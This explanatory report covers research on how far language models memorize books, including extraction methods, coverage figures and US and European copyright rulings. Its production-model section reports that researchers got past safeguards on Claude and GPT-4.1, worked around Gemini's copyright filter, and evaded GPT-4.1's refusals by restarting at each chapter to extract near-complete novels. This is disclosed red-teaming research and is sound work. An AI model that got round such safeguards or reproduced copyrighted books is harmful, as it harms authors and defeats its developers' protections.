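The team tested 14 open-weight models. For each book, a program took a passage of 100 tokens, computed p for the second 50 (the suffix), then moved forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. The team counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries on average. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

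Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter*. 43% of that book lies in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time, which is far above the threshold. The model's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

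For most of the 200 books, though, coverage was below 2%, even for Llama 3.1 70B. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% in every model. But a low figure can result from using short prefixes. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with prefixes of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800.

The test keeps feeding the model real text from the book, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book out. To see whether Llama could continue on its own, the team started it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity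 score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

They also checked that the method wasn't counting good guesses as memorization. They ran it on books published in 2025, after Meta had collected Llama's training data, and found nothing above the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, likewise produced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

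### Why neither side wins

Authors in the copyright suits have described language models as giant copying machines, while AI companies say the models contain only statistical correlations. Llama 3.1 70B fits the authors' description for *Harry Potter* but is much closer to the companies' description for *Sandman Slim*.

This helps authors whose books a model has memorized. If a court accepts that such a model is a copy, everyone who downloads the weights receives a copy of the book. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed. Cooper and colleagues write that if open-weight models turn out to have memorized many books, this could threaten the existence of the companies that train them.

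The same results hurt authors who bring class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The members of a class have to share the same legal and factual issues, but someone would have to test each book separately, and the results differ even among Ta-Nehisi Coates's books. This is a strong argument against class actions over memorization, but it has less force against a claim that a company downloaded pirated books, where the facts may be much the same for every author.

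Fair use may still protect the companies. A developer whose model memorizes a book but produces only new text has a strong defense. Publishing the weights makes that defense harder, because other people then receive the copy. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, and suggest that lawmakers may want to intervene. They would also place some responsibility on a user who runs thousands of prompts to get a single passage, though it would be harder to blame someone who got a whole novel by prompting with half a line. The paper discloses that Mark Lemley, who led the legal analysis with Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

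### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues had set the 0.1% threshold cautiously, without working out how low it could safely go. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried to work this out. They paired each of four books from Books3 with a newer one by the same author, published too late for Llama 3.1 to have trained on it. They then looked for the highest probability that the model gave to any suffix in the newer book, which indicates how well it can guess an author's prose without having memorized it. They excluded quotations from older works, such as the repeated ones from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the book paired with *The Hunger Games*.

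For Llama 3.1 70B, these limits lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so the 0.1% limit was extremely cautious and the books study had undercounted memorized text. By the new limits, the model has memorized about 69% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and 31% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. It is unclear how many of the original 200 books would still count as mostly unmemorized. Each limit also rests on one comparison book, so its error rate is unknown.

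The team found more reason to doubt extraction studies that use short passages. On Wikipedia articles, the language model OLMo 2 reproduced 10-token suffixes that were not in its training data about a quarter as often as suffixes that were. It almost never reproduced 50-token suffixes from outside its training data, and 50 tokens was the length used in the books study.

Because of the new limits, Cooper and colleagues had to change their terms. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may be memorized, but a user making a thousand tries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. They now call a passage extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorization and a user could almost certainly get it within a realistic number of tries. With 100,000 tries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. The model has memorized a much larger share of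 the novel, most of which no user could realistically get by repeated sampling. A court that accepts these figures would still have to decide whether the model is a copy of that larger share.

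## AVERI, Yale and the question of whether a model is a copy, 2026

By January 2026, Cooper had left Microsoft and was a research scientist at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new US nonprofit. AVERI wants independent auditors to check the leading AI companies' claims about the safety and security of their systems, with secure access to information that the companies keep private. It is mainly a think tank working on standards and tools for these audits, but it also plans some pilot audits with companies. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, co-founded AVERI in 2025. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he names Cooper as one of six colleagues on the staff. AVERI's funding comes from foundations, investors and some current and former employees of AI companies, and no single donor provides most of it.

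AVERI published a long paper on auditing when it launched. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the paper proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the external evaluations that AI companies already allow.

Cooper also had a research post in Yale's computer science department that January and became an assistant professor there later in 2026. Cooper's papers from March and July 2026 list Yale and Stanford as affiliations, but not AVERI. Before the appointment, Cooper's homepage listed three other planned affiliations at Yale: the Institute for Foundations of Data Science, the law school's Information Society Project, and a center that works on algorithms, data and market design. Cooper was already a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the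 internet and society.

### Books from production models

The 2025 study of memorized books used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's safeguards. Users of a production model can usually only send prompts and read the answers, so a researcher can't compute the probability of a passage or run a beam search. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract long passages.

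In August and September 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more without supplying further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the unmodified first request, although the team later had to work around a copyright filter on Gemini. The team had to get past safeguards before Claude and GPT-4.1 would begin.

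The team counted only long passages, with at least 100 matching words in the right order and small gaps allowed, because coincidence can't plausibly explain a match of that length. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
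| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the US. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. The team recovered none of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen, from any model. As a check, the team also included a novel published in July 2025, after the companies had collected their training data, and recovered none of it.

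Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the best single run, so the table can't be used to rank the models or to show that Claude had memorized more than the others. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team extracted more of the text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter. The refusals had suppressed memorized text without removing it, a distinction Cooper and others had described in their work on unlearning.

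GPT-4.1 produced no long passages from *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote scenes with the same characters and much the same events. These scenes don't count as memorization under Cooper's definition. They could still matter in court, because copyright can cover more than an author's exact words.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could output the plaintiffs' works. Their experiments produced such evidence for a few famous books. They told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Cooper was a Microsoft employee during the experiments, and Microsoft is OpenAI's co-defendant in the Times case. The paper discloses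 the job and states that the results should not be attributed to the company.

### Counting near misses

The production study allowed small differences because exact matching misses many near-verbatim copies. Cooper's earlier probability method required an exact match, so it did not count a continuation that differed by a single comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to include these near matches.

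Their main example is the passage in *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy as careless people. Given the first part of it, Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.1431 of producing the rest exactly, or about one try in seven. That isn't its most probable continuation, however. As Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, the most probable one has an ellipsis at the end where the book has a period. Its probability is 0.1477. A third version, two small edits from the original, has a probability of 0.0671. Any of the three would strike a reader as the same passage, so the chance of getting one of them is

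0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579

There are many more such versions. The team counted a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens would turn it into the original 50-token suffix. The quantity they wanted was the total probability of all of these:

p(near) = Σ P(v | prefix), for every v within five edits of the suffix

Nobody can add this up directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing just two of the 50 gives more than a trillion versions. Running the model repeatedly and counting the matches is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 runs per passage.

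The team used a form of beam search instead. They assumed a common setting in which the model picks each token at random from its 40 most probable ones. At every step, the search extends each of the 20 best partial continuations by those 40 tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the best 20. At the last step it keeps all 800. The researchers then discard any that are more than five edits from the original and add up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound, because the search can miss some versions. Finding it takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs. For the *Gatsby* passage it was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

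A search this narrow works because a model gives most tokens in a memorized passage a high probability. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87. Any token other than the most probable one at its position has a probability of at most one half, and the product of ten halves is below 0.001. At least 41 of the 50 tokens must therefore be the most probable ones, so a search that stays close to those tokens will usually find the versions that matter. It can still miss some versions, or miss a passage entirely.

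The team tested OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table gives the share of passages that each test counted as extracted:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the continuation made of first choices | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On Wikipedia text written after the model's training, all of these rates were close to zero.

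The difference was larger for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*. Of the 4,324 passages that the team could extract, 1,606 counted only because near misses were allowed. For 1,289 of those, the probability of the exact text was zero because it contained a token outside the model's top 40. The mismatch was often trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the book has none, and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 passages of this kind, so for this book exact matching undercounts more as models grow. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned from several editions of the novel, but they haven't tested this. On Wikipedia, the exact text accounted for a slightly larger share of the total in bigger models.

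The near-verbatim figure is more useful for copyright, since a difference as small as an extra space would hardly weaken a claim that a novel was copied. It is less suited to privacy, where one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

### Munich and London

Until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to whether a model itself is a copy. That month, two of them reached opposite results.

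GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that both the outputs and the lyrics memorized in the model infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The Munich judges relied heavily on computer-science research about memorization, while the London court relied more on expert witnesses. The two courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model, so both rulings can be right.

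No US court has decided whether a model is a copy. Several have rejected a broader claim, that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. *The rare bug is an existential threat* quotes one judge's response to the idea that Meta's model is similar to Sarah Silverman's book: "That makes my head explode when I try to understand that." The claim about memorization covers only the works that someone can show are in the weights.

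### What a court would call a copy

In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) tried to predict how US judges will decide whether a model is a copy. This is difficult because courts are used to music files that play the same song every time and compiled programs that run the same instructions. A language model's weights hold statistical relationships, and its output usually depends partly on chance, so the model might or might not produce a given work. Courts have never had to decide whether storing information in that form is making a copy under copyright law.

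The wording of the US Copyright Act doesn't settle whether a model is a copy. Under the Act, a work is in a copy when someone has fixed it there "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, that would mean an unauthorized copy is never a copy, and courts have ignored that reading for decades. Judges will therefore have to reason from the law's purpose. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they think it is the most likely outcome under current law.

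Cooper's own measurements show how awkward such a rule would be. Llama 3.1 70B would count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, which it reproduces when prompted with half a line. It would probably not count as a copy of the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that it has memorized but that no user could realistically extract, although the same weights encode both. If a company added a filter that made extraction hard, its model would stop being a copy, even with the same weights, until someone published the weights or found a better prompt. The rule would, however, spare developers from liability for text that nobody will ever see, and a judge could apply it by looking at the model's output.

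Judges would also have to watch for prompts that contribute more to the output than the model does. Some researchers run a computer search for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and count the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missed shots out of Llama 2 13B. The method also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model can't have memorized because it was trained long before then.

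The prediction differs from Cooper and Grimmelmann's 2024 argument that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, even if nobody has yet found a way to extract it. Much of the difference arises because the earlier essay interprets the Act's definition of a copy, while the later article forecasts what judges will do. Someone could accept both and conclude that the judges will be wrong. But Cooper's published position on the Act itself has also changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann relied on its definition, whereas Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law "largely unhelpful". The change of co-author may also matter. Lemley discloses having represented the defendants in some of the cases that the article discusses, including Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, and had no clients as of July 2026.

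Extraction also matters to fair use. In October 2026, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, submitted *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) to the New York court hearing the copyright suits against OpenAI. He argues that the court should judge how far OpenAI transformed the works by looking at what the model outputs under realistic conditions, and cites Cooper's study of open-weight models in support. He relies on earlier cases, such as the one over Google's book scans, in which courts excused copying that did not pass an author's expression on to new readers. The brief formally supports neither side, but most of its arguments would help OpenAI, since Sag considers the training highly transformative and the plaintiffs' claimed harms largely unsupported.

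By Sag's standard, the *Harry Potter* text from Claude is weak evidence, because the researchers bypassed safeguards and spent about $120 on a novel that costs far less in a shop. Gemini's result is harder to dismiss, because it began with an ordinary request and produced three quarters of the book for $2.44. However, the researchers had to ask the chatbot to continue 171 times, and few people read novels that way.
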